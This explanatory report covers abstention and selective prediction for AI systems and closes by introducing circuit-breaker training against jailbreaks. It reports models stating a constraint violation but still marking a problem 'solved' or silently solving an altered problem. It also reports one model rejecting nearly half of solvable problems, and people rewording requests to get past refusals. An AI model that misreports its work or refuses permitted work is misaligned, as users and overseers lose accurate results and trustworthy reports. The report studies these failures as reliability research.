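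Chow's rule compares c with the error probability of the next case, not with the average over all the cases answered. The assistant should therefore abstain on the third band, even though answering it would give a selective risk of 12.5% at 80% coverage, which is below 20%. That average is low because it includes the 600 easier questions. The third band on its own would add 60 errors and save only 200 × 0.2 = 40 in abstention costs.

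The firm needs only a rough value for c, because 60% coverage is the best of these options for any c between 0.14 and 0.30. At c = 0.1 the assistant should answer only the top band, and at c = 0.4 it should also answer the third.

According to Chow, an operator can calculate the error rate from how the share of rejected cases changes with the threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to answer a case with a 30% chance of error adds 0.3 expected errors. An operator with accurate probabilities can therefore predict the error rate by counting the cases at each score, without knowing any of the right answers.

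### Choosing a target risk or a target coverage

It can be hard to quantify how much worse an error is than an abstention. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where it is unclear how to weigh a handover against a driving error. An operator can instead set a maximum selective risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise selective risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that these two formulations and Chow's cost-based one lead to the same kind of rule, in which the system answers when the probability of error is below a threshold and abstains when it is above. At exactly the threshold, the system may have to choose at random.

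For example, suppose the firm wants a selective risk of at most 10%. Answering the top two bands gives a risk of 6.7% and answering the top three gives 12.5%, so the best policy is to answer the top two and a random half of the third. The system then gives 700 answers with 40 + 30 = 70 errors, which is exactly 10%. A firm that instead required at least 70% coverage would get the same policy. In practice, confidence scores usually vary finely enough that a system rarely needs to choose at random.

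The target risk in this example is 10%, but the assistant answers some questions with a 30% chance of error because the easy questions bring the average down. An employee whose question falls in the third band may not realise that the firm's 10% target doesn't apply to that question.

Mohri and colleagues point out that every level of coverage corresponds to some cost of rejection, c, so choosing a target risk also implies a value for c. Answering half of the third band is optimal only if c is 0.3, which means that a wrong answer is about three times as bad as an abstention. A manager who thinks errors are worse than that should set a lower target risk.

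### When the probabilities are wrong

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated error probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Suppose the assistant gives 85% confidence to some "yes, reclaim the tax" answers and some "no" answers, but is right on 70% of these "yes" answers and 95% of these "no" answers. A single threshold of 0.8 lets both through. With c = 0.2, the assistant should hold back these "yes" answers, so "yes" needs a higher threshold than "no".

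Mohri and colleagues trained a separate model to decide which outputs to reject. They tested it on decontextualisation, or rewriting a sentence so that it makes sense outside its passage. The rejector learned from 2,000 of the rewriting model's outputs, which people had labelled as acceptable or not. Its training used an approximation of Chow's cost, because the cost itself is computationally very hard to minimise. At half the original error rate, the rejector improved coverage by about 25% over the simpler methods and came within about 3% of the theoretical limit. However, each rejector is trained for one value of c, so a firm that changes its mind about costs has to train another.

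### Comparing systems at equal coverage

The risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among answered questions against the share answered, for every threshold the firm could have chosen. For the 1,000 questions, the error rate is 3% for the most confident answers, 6.7% at 60% coverage, 12.5% at 80% and 22% when the assistant answers everything. The area under the curve (AURC) is about 0.076, assuming a random order within each confidence band. Ranking all the answers randomly would give 0.22, and ranking all 780 right answers ahead of the 220 wrong ones would give 0.026.

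*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. When n answers are ranked from most to least confident, an error at position k adds 1/j to the selective risk at every position j from k to n. With 1,000 answers, an error in first place adds about eleven times as much to AURC as one in 500th place. AURC can also fail to improve when a system becomes more accurate and its ranking stays equally good.

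Traub and colleagues instead divide the errors among answered cases by all cases, including the unanswered ones. At 60% coverage, this "generalised risk" is 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4% instead of 6.7%. They call the area under its curve AUGRC, and in it an error in first place counts only about twice as much as one in 500th place. When they compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, using AUGRC instead of AURC substantially changed the rankings on five of them. A researcher who wants a general comparison of scores should therefore check whether the best score depends on the measure. A firm that already knows its c can ignore AURC and AUGRC and compare the total cost at each system's best threshold.

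A model trained to abstain has no adjustable threshold, so it usually gives a single point instead of a curve. Zhang and colleagues compare it with a thresholded system by moving the threshold until both answer the same share of questions. If both start from the same model, the remaining difference in risk can be split exactly into two parts. With κ for coverage, the selective risk is

risk = r₀ ÷ κ − G_ans − ((1 − κ) ÷ κ) × G_dis

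where r₀ is the original model's error rate at full coverage. G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that training has turned into right ones, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

For the assistant at 60% coverage, r₀ is 0.22, G_ans is 0 because a threshold doesn't change any answers, and G_dis is 180 ÷ 400 = 0.45. The formula gives a risk of 0.367 − 0 − 0.667 × 0.45, or 6.7%. A retrained version might also answer 600 questions but get only 30 wrong, for a risk of 5%. If it withheld 170 of the original errors and corrected another 20, its G_dis would be 0.425. It would then be slightly worse than the simple threshold at choosing what to withhold, and its lower risk would come entirely from better answers.

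A system can also abstain at the right rate but on the wrong cases. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. One 4-billion-parameter model, trained on explanations from a stronger model, chose to solve 82.4% of the maths problems, close to the 81.8% it was able to solve, but only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right. It would have done better by attempting every problem, which would have been the right decision 81.8% of the time. A version trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each right decision, decided correctly 87.8% of the time.

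### Guarantees from a labelled sample

The assistant's 6.7% risk at 60% coverage comes from 40 errors in 600 answers, and another 600 questions might have produced 50. Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binomial bound to allow for this. Given k errors in n answers, the upper limit b is the solution of

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^{n−j} = δ

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate is b. For k = 40, n = 600 and δ = 0.05, b is about 8.6%, which means that a true rate of 8.6% would produce 40 or fewer errors in only one sample in twenty. If the firm fixed the threshold before looking at these answers, it can therefore state with 95% confidence that the selective risk is at most 8.6%. With 4 errors in 60 answers, the observed rate is the same but the limit is 14.6%.

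Firms usually choose the threshold by looking at the data, and the one that looks best may have a low error rate partly by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method allows for this by limiting the number of thresholds it tries and splitting δ between them. It sorts the labelled cases by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. If the bound on the error rate is below the target, it tries a lower threshold to answer more cases. Otherwise it tries a higher one. With 1,000 cases this takes ten steps, so each step gets a δ of 0.005 instead of 0.05. For 40 errors in 600 answers, this raises the bound from 8.6% to about 9.7%. A firm with a 9% target could use this threshold if it had fixed it in advance, but not if it had found it by this search.

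The method was tested on image classifiers at a confidence of 99.9%. The table gives results for ResNet-50, a neural network, on ImageNet photographs. Each threshold was set using about 25,000 labelled images and tested on a similar number of fresh images.

| Maximum error rate | Coverage | Error rate measured on fresh images |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 96% | 24.5% |
| 10% | 65% | 9.9% |
| 5% | 49% | 4.7% |
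| 2% | 26% | 1.6% |

The measured error stayed below the limit in every row, but coverage fell steeply. The guarantee applies only to the error rate. If the confidence score ranks answers badly, the method may answer few cases or fail to reach the target.

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues developed, gives a somewhat different guarantee. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes it as a way to keep the expected value of a loss at or below a chosen level α. The loss must be bounded and must move in only one direction as the threshold changes. Selective risk doesn't meet the second condition, because raising the threshold can remove more right answers than wrong ones. A loss of 1 for each wrong answer sent out, averaged over all questions, does meet it. For this loss the method picks the lowest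 threshold at which

(wrong answers sent out + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of labelled questions. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next answer is wrong.

With α = 5% and 1,000 questions, the assistant is allowed 49 wrong answers. It can therefore answer the top two bands and about 30 questions from the third, or about 630 questions in total. About 7.8% of those answers are wrong, because the 5% limit applies to all 1,000 questions. The guarantee holds only on average over possible labelled samples, whereas the binomial bound holds for at least 95% of individual samples.

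Both methods assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones. The binomial bound requires independent cases from one unchanging source. Conformal risk control requires only exchangeability, meaning that every order of the old and new cases is equally likely. A change in tax law or a new foreign subsidiary would break either assumption, but the calculated limit would not change to reflect it.

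Repeated checking can also invalidate a guarantee. If each of 20 independent checks has a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) proposes a bound on selective risk that remains valid however often the operator checks it. The calculation divides errors by coverage, so it includes a minimum coverage to keep the divisor from getting too small.

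Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested such guarantees on three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They call their method conformal risk control, but it uses the binomial bound. They set a 10% error limit at 95% confidence and split about 1,170 school science questions in half 500 times, using one half to choose the threshold and the other to test it. The measured error exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of the splits, when it should have done so in at most 5%.

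Salem and colleagues attribute the excess to the small number of labelled questions. The method also chooses among 100 candidate thresholds without splitting δ between them, which probably adds to the excess. Drawing both halves from one pool probably adds to it too, because errors missing from the first half turn up in the second and make the chosen threshold look worse than it would on new questions.

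### Abstention can widen gaps between groups

A guarantee on the overall error rate allows one group of users to receive far more errors than another. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 questions are about domestic tax and 200 about foreign tax, and the assistant still answers the 600 it is most confident about.

| | Domestic | Foreign | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Error rate at full coverage | 16% | 45% | 22% |
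| Questions answered | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Errors among those answered | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Error rate among those answered | 3% | 40% | 6.7% |

Abstention cuts the domestic error rate by more than four-fifths but barely changes the foreign one. Employees also get answers to only 30% of foreign questions, compared with 68% of domestic ones. With c = 0.2, the assistant should answer no foreign questions unless it can pick out the safe ones. Answering none would reduce the total cost from 120 to 108.

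In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. They chose datasets in which models tend to rely on a misleading clue. For example, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who may not yet have been diagnosed or treated.

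Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained much less and sometimes lost. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge how one sentence relates to another, answering only half of the examples instead of all of them raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. On CelebA, where the task is to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell. In that group, the model was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident.

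Jones and colleagues explain this using the margin, which is the model's confidence in an answer, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Abstention removes the answers with margins near zero. Suppose a group's margins form a bell curve centred on −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, so the model gets most of the group wrong. There are then about 90 right answers for every 100 wrong ones at a confidence of 0.1, but only about 14 at a confidence of 2. Removing the uncertain answers therefore leaves a larger share of wrong ones. In a group where the model is mostly right, the curve is centred above zero, and abstention increases the share of right answers.

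Even when abstention helps every group, it may help the group with the highest error rate least. For comparison, Jones and colleagues imagine a system that keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them without regard to group. In the accounts example, that system would have an error rate of about 17% on the foreign questions it answers, instead of 40%.

They also derive a condition that a real system must meet to do at least as well as the reference for the worst group at every threshold. It applies when every group starts with more than half its answers right. At the lowest confidence, the density of cases in the other groups divided by the density in the worst group must not exceed the other groups' error rate divided by the worst group's. For the assistant, the ratio of error rates is 16% ÷ 45%, or about 0.36, so a foreign question would have to be at least 2.8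 times as likely as a domestic one to fall at the bottom of the confidence scale. In their simulations, systems rarely met the condition.

Reducing the accuracy gap between groups before any abstention worked best. Jones and colleagues did this by retraining the models to minimise the worst group's error instead of the average error. Abstention then raised accuracy in every group, at close to the reference rate. This training needs a group label for every example, which an operator may not have. The models were image and text classifiers that predate today's chatbots, so the gaps may differ in size for newer systems, but the explanation based on margins applies to any system that abstains below a confidence threshold.

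### What a guarantee for each group costs

Salem and colleagues studied the problem in language models, grouping questions by difficulty instead of by who asks them. They set a single threshold using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a set in which half the questions were hard. The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B. Most of the breaches for Qwen3-4B were probably small, because its average error rate was 9.9%. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, the error rate exceeded the limit in 0% of trials for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 11% for Gemma-3-4B.

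This test was partly circular because a question counted as hard if the model itself gave a low confidence score. When Salem and colleagues used another model's scores to define difficulty, the single threshold still broke the limit in 31% to 39% of trials, compared with 2% to 7% for separate thresholds.

Separate 95% guarantees for five groups don't give 95% confidence that all five hold. Salem and colleagues therefore divide δ by the number of groups, so each of five groups gets 1% instead of 5%. They also arrange the groups in a tree, with the whole population at the top. The system first checks a question against the threshold of its most specific group. If the question fails there, or if the group has too few labelled cases for a guarantee, the system tries the broader group above it. It sets each broader group's threshold using only the questions that went unanswered in the groups below.

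The table shows the results on the science questions without any change in the mix, for a 10% limit.

| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, group guarantees | Error rate, one threshold | Error rate, group guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85% | 48% | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 48% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29% | 8% | 5.4% | 2.5% |

Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B never exceeded the 10% error limit in 500 trials, and Gemma-3-4B exceeded it in 3% of them. However, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B lost 37 and 22 points of coverage. Their error rates were only about 2%, so the method withheld many answers that the limit would have permitted. The lower error rates also don't show that the method is better at choosing which questions to answer, because Salem and colleagues didn't report the error rate of a single threshold at the same 48% coverage.

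About 11 of the 37 points of coverage that Qwen3-4B lost came from dividing δ by five. The model still had no breaches without that step, so in this test the stricter guarantee reduced coverage with no measured gain in safety. The step mattered more on MMLU-Pro, which has many subject groups. Leaving it out there raised the share of trials with a breach from 0.6% to 14%. But the model answered less than 2% of those questions either way, too few to be useful.

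Group guarantees also need labelled cases from every group. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is at most 10%, a firm needs at least 29 answers with no errors, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. If the firm splits the 5% chance of a false guarantee equally between domestic and foreign questions, each group needs 36 answers. If it splits its questions into 20 groups by country, each group needs 57, and more if the assistant makes any mistakes. A small firm may take years to collect that many questions about a country where it has one client.

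## Making a language model abstain

The firm can get its assistant to withhold doubtful answers in three ways. It can state in the prompt how sure the model must be before answering. It can train the model to say "I don't know", or buy one already trained to do so. It can also leave the model unchanged and have a separate program withhold any answer whose confidence is below the threshold, as in the earlier examples. In each case, the firm starts with a model that has probably learned to guess, because developers compare models on tests that reward guessing.

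### Why test scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring helps hallucinations (plausible falsehoods) persist through the later stages of training. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p points, and declining scores 0, so guessing raises the expected score whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. A developer who keeps whichever changes raise the score will therefore end up with a model that guesses.

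Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks. Nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for declining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies on a scale of 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may get a lower grade than a fair reply containing a false statement. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that adding a few specialised hallucination tests will help much while the main tests still reward guessing.

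Greater knowledge won't remove the problem either. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained will state false birthdays for at least 20% of the people whose birthdays are in that text. A search tool helps when it finds the answer, but otherwise the scoring still favours a guess.

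OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. One often abstains and the other almost never does. The coverage and selective risk in the table are calculated from OpenAI's figures.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 48% | 99% |
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 22% | 24% |
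| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Selective risk | 54% | 76% |

o4-mini scores higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini when only right answers count, but the difference is only 2 right answers per 100 questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini also gives 49 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, so deducting 0.05 points for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

Some of the gap may come from differences in the models' factual knowledge. But if o4-mini had dropped answers at random until its coverage was 48%, it would have had about 12% right, compared with 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Even with abstention, gpt-5-thinking-mini is far from reliable, since more than half of the answers it gives are wrong. If each correct answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, both models would score below a model that declined every question.

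### Telling the model what a mistake costs

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

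for answering. This is positive exactly when p is above t, so answering pays only above the target. At t = 0.8 the penalty is 4 points. A model that is 85% sure expects 0.85 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25 points from answering, and one that is 75% sure expects to lose 0.25. The rule is Chow's rule rewritten as a test score, with c = 0.2.

The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would be worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds.

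Stating the target matters because a question alone doesn't show how cautious its author wants the model to be. When the penalty for wrong answers is stated, a single model can adapt to each target and score best on every test. Otherwise, a model that abstains often will score best on some tests and one that rarely abstains will score best on others.

To use this method, the firm would first work out the target, t, from its costs. It would then put the target and the penalty in the prompt, along with the exact words the model should use to decline. Finally, it would test the assistant at several targets on questions with known answers. Coverage should fall as the target rises, and the share of given answers that are right should stay above the target. Kalai and colleagues call this property behavioural calibration, and it doesn't require the model to state a probability.

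Telling a model to answer only if it knows can't help when the model misjudges what it knows. Kalai and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 this instruction and asked for the birthday of a member of their team. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Yang and colleagues studied models that choose between solving a problem and passing it on, and also found that prompting alone did not produce reliable choices.

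### Questions that should be rejected

Some questions have no right answer, however much a model knows. An employee might ask how much tax the firm reclaimed on its March client dinner when there was no dinner in March. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models decline such questions. It also examines the effect of training models to reason, meaning to write out a long series of steps before answering.

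It compares two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning training raised accuracy but weakened abstention, even in maths and science, where reasoning models are strongest. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made its answers more accurate, but the share of unanswerable questions it declined did not improve on one set of maths problems and fell on another. A system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) describing when not to answer improved abstention in both the reasoning models and the chat models.

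The scoring argument suggests a reason why: a model never gains by declining if training rewards only a correct final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) adds that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable, but fail to refuse explicitly when it isn't.

Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined factual questions more often than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o. Both results can be true because not knowing a fact and overlooking a flaw in a question are different failures.

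More recent models vary widely. *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 12 models on engineering problems in October 2026. Half of the problems were impossible, such as a steel beam loaded beyond what it can carry or a turbine disk spinning faster than its burst speed. The models had to return several numbers and report the problem as "solved" or "cannot solve". The table shows seven of the 12 models.

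| Model | Impossible problems rejected | Possible problems rejected | Possible problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 38 of 38 | 0 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 38 of 38 | 0 of 38 | 37 of 38 |
| Fable 5.1 | 32 of 38 | 0 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 29 of 38 | 18 of 38 | 6 of 38 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 of 38 | 0 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Opus 5 | 10 of 38 | 0 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 of 38 | 0 of 38 | 36 of 38 |

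The best current models rejected every impossible problem and no possible ones, so a model can be careful and still be useful. The test needs to include possible problems because correct rejections alone can make a model that rejects too much look good. GPT-6-Luna correctly rejected 29 impossible problems, but it also rejected almost half of the possible ones.

Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 both accepted beams loaded 10% to 30% beyond collapse. When Yang and Wang asked separately for the maximum load or speed, every model's typical error was at most 0.014%, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the Opus models' failures. Yang and Wang examined 74 replies in which the Opus models or Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted an impossible problem. In 27 of them, all from the Opus models, the model stated or printed the violation and still reported "solved". In another 29, the model answered an altered problem, such as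 one with a stronger beam.

The original wording was part of the problem, because it didn't specify which of two beam sections sets the limit at the middle support. On the more generous reading, only 6 of the 20 supposedly impossible beams are impossible. But when Yang and Wang stated the rule explicitly, Opus 5 still rejected only 5 of the 20.

They also tried a confidence target of 90%, with 1 point for a right answer, a 9-point deduction for a wrong one and 0 for "cannot solve". Opus 4.8 went from rejecting 5 of 18 impossible disks to rejecting all 18, and Opus 5 went from 9 to 18. Neither rejected a possible disk. Given the same instruction, Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, rejected 16 of 20 possible beams. After correction for the experiment's 40 comparisons, the improvement in Opus 4.8 and the false alarms in Haiku 5.5 remain statistically significant, but the improvement in Opus 5 does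 not. The instruction may have worked partly by reminding the models that they could decline.

Asking a separate question worked better than any change to the wording. On 40 new impossible designs, Opus 5 accepted 21 when it had to give a full answer with a single status. When asked only whether the load or speed was achievable, it rejected all 40, and it wrongly rejected none of 40 possible designs. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all 20 impossible beams in the same test, also without a false alarm. The accounts assistant could likewise check whether the March dinner exists before it looks for the tax, though this would require an extra call to the model.

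These experiments cover only two kinds of engineering problem, with about 20 items per condition, so a model that did perfectly here may still miss other flaws. They do show that we can't infer a model's ability to spot an impossible request from how it answers one.

### Training a model to decline

Supervised training gives the model examples to imitate. In R-Tuning, which Zhang and colleagues used in their comparison, developers run the model on questions with known answers and grade the results. They then write a target reply for each question, which gives the right answer and adds "I am sure" if the model was originally right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. After the model has been trained on these targets, an "unsure" reply counts as an abstention.

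Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own replies. In TruthRL, the model answers each training question several times and a second model grades the replies. A right answer scores 1, declining to answer scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1, the same as under a confidence target of 0.5. Training then makes the better-scoring replies more likely.

In principle, developers could set a model's caution by changing the reward for declining to answer. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and declining scores r. A model with probability p of being correct then does better by answering if p − (1 − p) > r, or p > (1 + r)/2. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should produce thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, and quite different levels of coverage. When Zhang and colleagues trained separate models with these three rewards, average coverage was almost the same, at 55%, 56% and 55%.

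When declining earned a reward of −1, no better than a wrong answer, the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9, coverage fell abruptly, and raising the reward further had little consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues cite Che and colleagues, who attribute this collapse to a vanishing training signal. The training method scores each reply relative to other replies to the same question. If the model declines every time, all the replies get the same reward, and training no longer pushes the model towards answering.

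Training a model to abstain can also make it worse at answering questions. Yang and colleagues had each of six models attempt every question five times, and labelled the question "self-solve" if enough attempts were right and "delegate" otherwise. They then trained the models to predict these labels before answering. After supervised training on the labels alone, the models kept on average 34% of their original performance in maths and 20% in science. Adding a written reason to each label raised this to roughly 83% to 90%. Models trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a decision that matched the label and −1 for one that didn't, kept all of their original performance.

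A developer who trains a model to decline should therefore retest its performance on ordinary tasks as well as its abstentions. A separate probe does not change the model, but it performed worse in this study. On maths, its macro-F1 (average performance over the two decisions, with a maximum of 1) was about 0.70 for the two smallest models, compared with about 0.85 after reinforcement learning.

### Withholding answers from outside the model

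The third route is the threshold rule from the previous section. The firm sets the threshold using questions with known answers. The confidence score need not come from the model that wrote the answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a system that checks scientific claims against written evidence. One model splits a claim into the conditions that must hold for the claim to be true and marks the critical ones. A second model estimates how strongly the evidence supports each condition and how strongly it contradicts it. The confidence score is the largest difference between these two estimates among the critical conditions, ignoring sign, and the system abstains if the score falls below the threshold. The paper reports that abstention substantially lowered the error rate at moderate coverage, while the choice among six language models made only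 a modest difference to accuracy.

If the accounts assistant uses the largest margin as its confidence, it can give a confident answer when one condition has almost no support. Suppose the firm can reclaim tax on the client dinner only if the dinner was for business and the country gives refunds to foreign firms. The file clearly shows a business dinner, with a margin of 0.9, but contains almost nothing about refunds, with a margin of 0.05. Abdaljalil and colleagues' rule for questions gives a "yes" if at least one condition is supported and none is contradicted, so the system would answer "yes" with a confidence of 0.9. For tax, it would be safer to require support for every critical condition, as they do when verifying claims, and to use the smallest margin as the confidence.

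Zhang and colleagues tested whether training a model to decline works better than an outside rule when the model answers the same share of questions either way. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions, and the table averages the results over all nine combinations. The outside rule uses an activation probe, first on the original model and then on a version trained only to give more correct answers.

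| Training to decline | Coverage | Error rate after this training | Outside rule, original model | Outside rule, accuracy-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 43% | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 56% | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 41% | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The outside rule, applied to the original model, had a lower error rate than R-Tuning and UCPO (a newer reinforcement-learning method) but a higher one than TruthRL. TruthRL made fewer errors because its training had also improved the answers it gave. It was no better at choosing when to abstain. The original model would have got 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined wrong, compared with 84.6% of those declined by an outside rule based on semantic entropy.

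Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the models for accuracy alone and added the outside rule afterwards. Against the three versions of TruthRL, this combination had the lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower on average. That average advantage came entirely from one model, Qwen3-8B, where the gap was 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL's error rate was 0.3 points lower on average. The adjustable threshold is therefore a stronger reason to use the outside rule than its small advantage in error rate.

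Training the model for accuracy often made its own confidence signals less informative, so the firm would have to refit the probe after every such update. The comparison covers small models answering factual questions from memory, and Zhang and colleagues leave larger models and agents to future work.

### Stopping partway through a solution

A rule outside the model can act while the model is still working. If a reasoning model makes a mistake on the second line of a long solution, finishing the solution wastes time and money. Checking before the model starts avoids this waste, but the question alone gives little sign of where the solution will go wrong.

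In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) estimate V after every token, where V is the probability that the final answer will be right, given the question and the text so far. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and stopping is worth r, a value in between that reflects how useful the fallback is. The program stops the model as soon as V falls below r. If the fallback is an accountant who costs a fifth as much as an error, r is 0.8.

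To estimate V, they let the model finish many solutions and labelled each one right or wrong. They then trained a small neural network as an activation probe to predict that label at every point in the solution. They used a separate sample to set the threshold that would stop a chosen share of solutions. On new problems, the share stopped differed from the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average.

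Davidov and colleagues prove that, if V is exact, this rule does at least as well as never stopping or checking only before the model starts. It is less certain to beat a single check made later, because a model sometimes corrects its own mistake, and the rule may stop it at the first low value before it can do so.

The tests used two small models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Phi-3-mini got 16% of a set of olympiad problems right. When the program stopped 90% of its attempts, 64% of the finished answers were right, against 34% for the best rival method. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share of right answers rose from 43% to 91%, against 75% for the best rival. On average, the program stopped attempts in the first half of the solution. The method saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as a check made before the start when it stopped 10% of attempts, and 92% to 95% as many when it stopped 90%.

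The network also worked on problems of a different difficulty from its training problems. A network trained on school maths did nearly as well on olympiad problems as one trained on olympiad problems. This is encouraging for a firm with few labelled examples, although both sets are maths problems, which don't resemble tax questions.

### The right answers that abstention loses

Abstention can make a model less useful because it withholds some right answers. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, about 15% of the answers withheld using semantic entropy were right. If the accounts assistant withheld 440 of 1,000 answers at that rate, employees would lose about 68 right answers and be spared about 372 wrong ones. With c = 0.2, the 440 abstentions are as bad as 88 errors, far fewer than the 372 avoided, so the firm would be much better off.

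The balance depends on how hard the questions are. The next table shows the calculated effect of stopping partway on every 100 problems in Davidov and colleagues' tests. Total cost is the number of wrong answers plus 0.2 for each abandoned problem.

| Problems and model | Abandoned | Right | Wrong | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, Phi-3-mini | 0 | 87 | 13 | 13 |
| | 10 | 83 | 7 | 9 |
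| | 90 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Olympiad, Phi-3-mini | 0 | 16 | 84 | 84 |
| | 90 | 6 | 4 | 22 |
| Olympiad, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0 | 43 | 57 | 57 |
| | 90 | 9 | 1 | 19 |

On school maths, abandoning 10 problems in 100 loses 4 right answers and prevents 6 wrong ones, which lowers the total cost. Abandoning 90 loses 77 right answers and prevents 13 wrong ones, which leaves the firm worse off than if the model never abstained. On olympiad problems, abandoning 90% cuts the cost by about two-thirds or more, because most of the abandoned answers would have been wrong. A complaint that a model declines too often may therefore be justified for easy questions but not for hard ones.

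The loss also depends on what the model offers when it doesn't give a full answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can leave out a detail it is unsure of, express doubt or ask a question. Someone who asks for a birthday may find "sometime in autumn" useful, and the model can be much surer of it than of an exact date. Similarly, the accounts assistant could explain which documents a foreign tax refund usually requires and leave the accountant to decide only whether the firm qualifies.

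## Training a circuit breaker into a model

Abstention works when a model is likely to be wrong, but a model asked to forge an invoice may be fully capable of doing it. Developers usually handle such requests through refusal training, which teaches the model to decline them. A person who finds a wording that gets past the refusal can then obtain the whole harmful answer. Representation rerouting, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant to stop the model from completing that answer even after the refusal has failed.

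### Two sets of examples and two losses

The developer makes two copies of a working chatbot, freezing one to preserve the original activations and training the other. During training, both copies process the same text, and a loss (a penalty that training is meant to reduce) compares their activations.

Training uses two sets of examples. The circuit breaker set contains harmful outputs. To build it, Zou and colleagues had a language model without safety restrictions write harmful requests and answers in many categories, then removed any that closely resembled the requests in HarmBench, the benchmark they later used for testing. The retain set contains behaviour the model should keep. Theirs included ordinary conversations and XSTest, a collection of questions that tests for exaggerated refusal.

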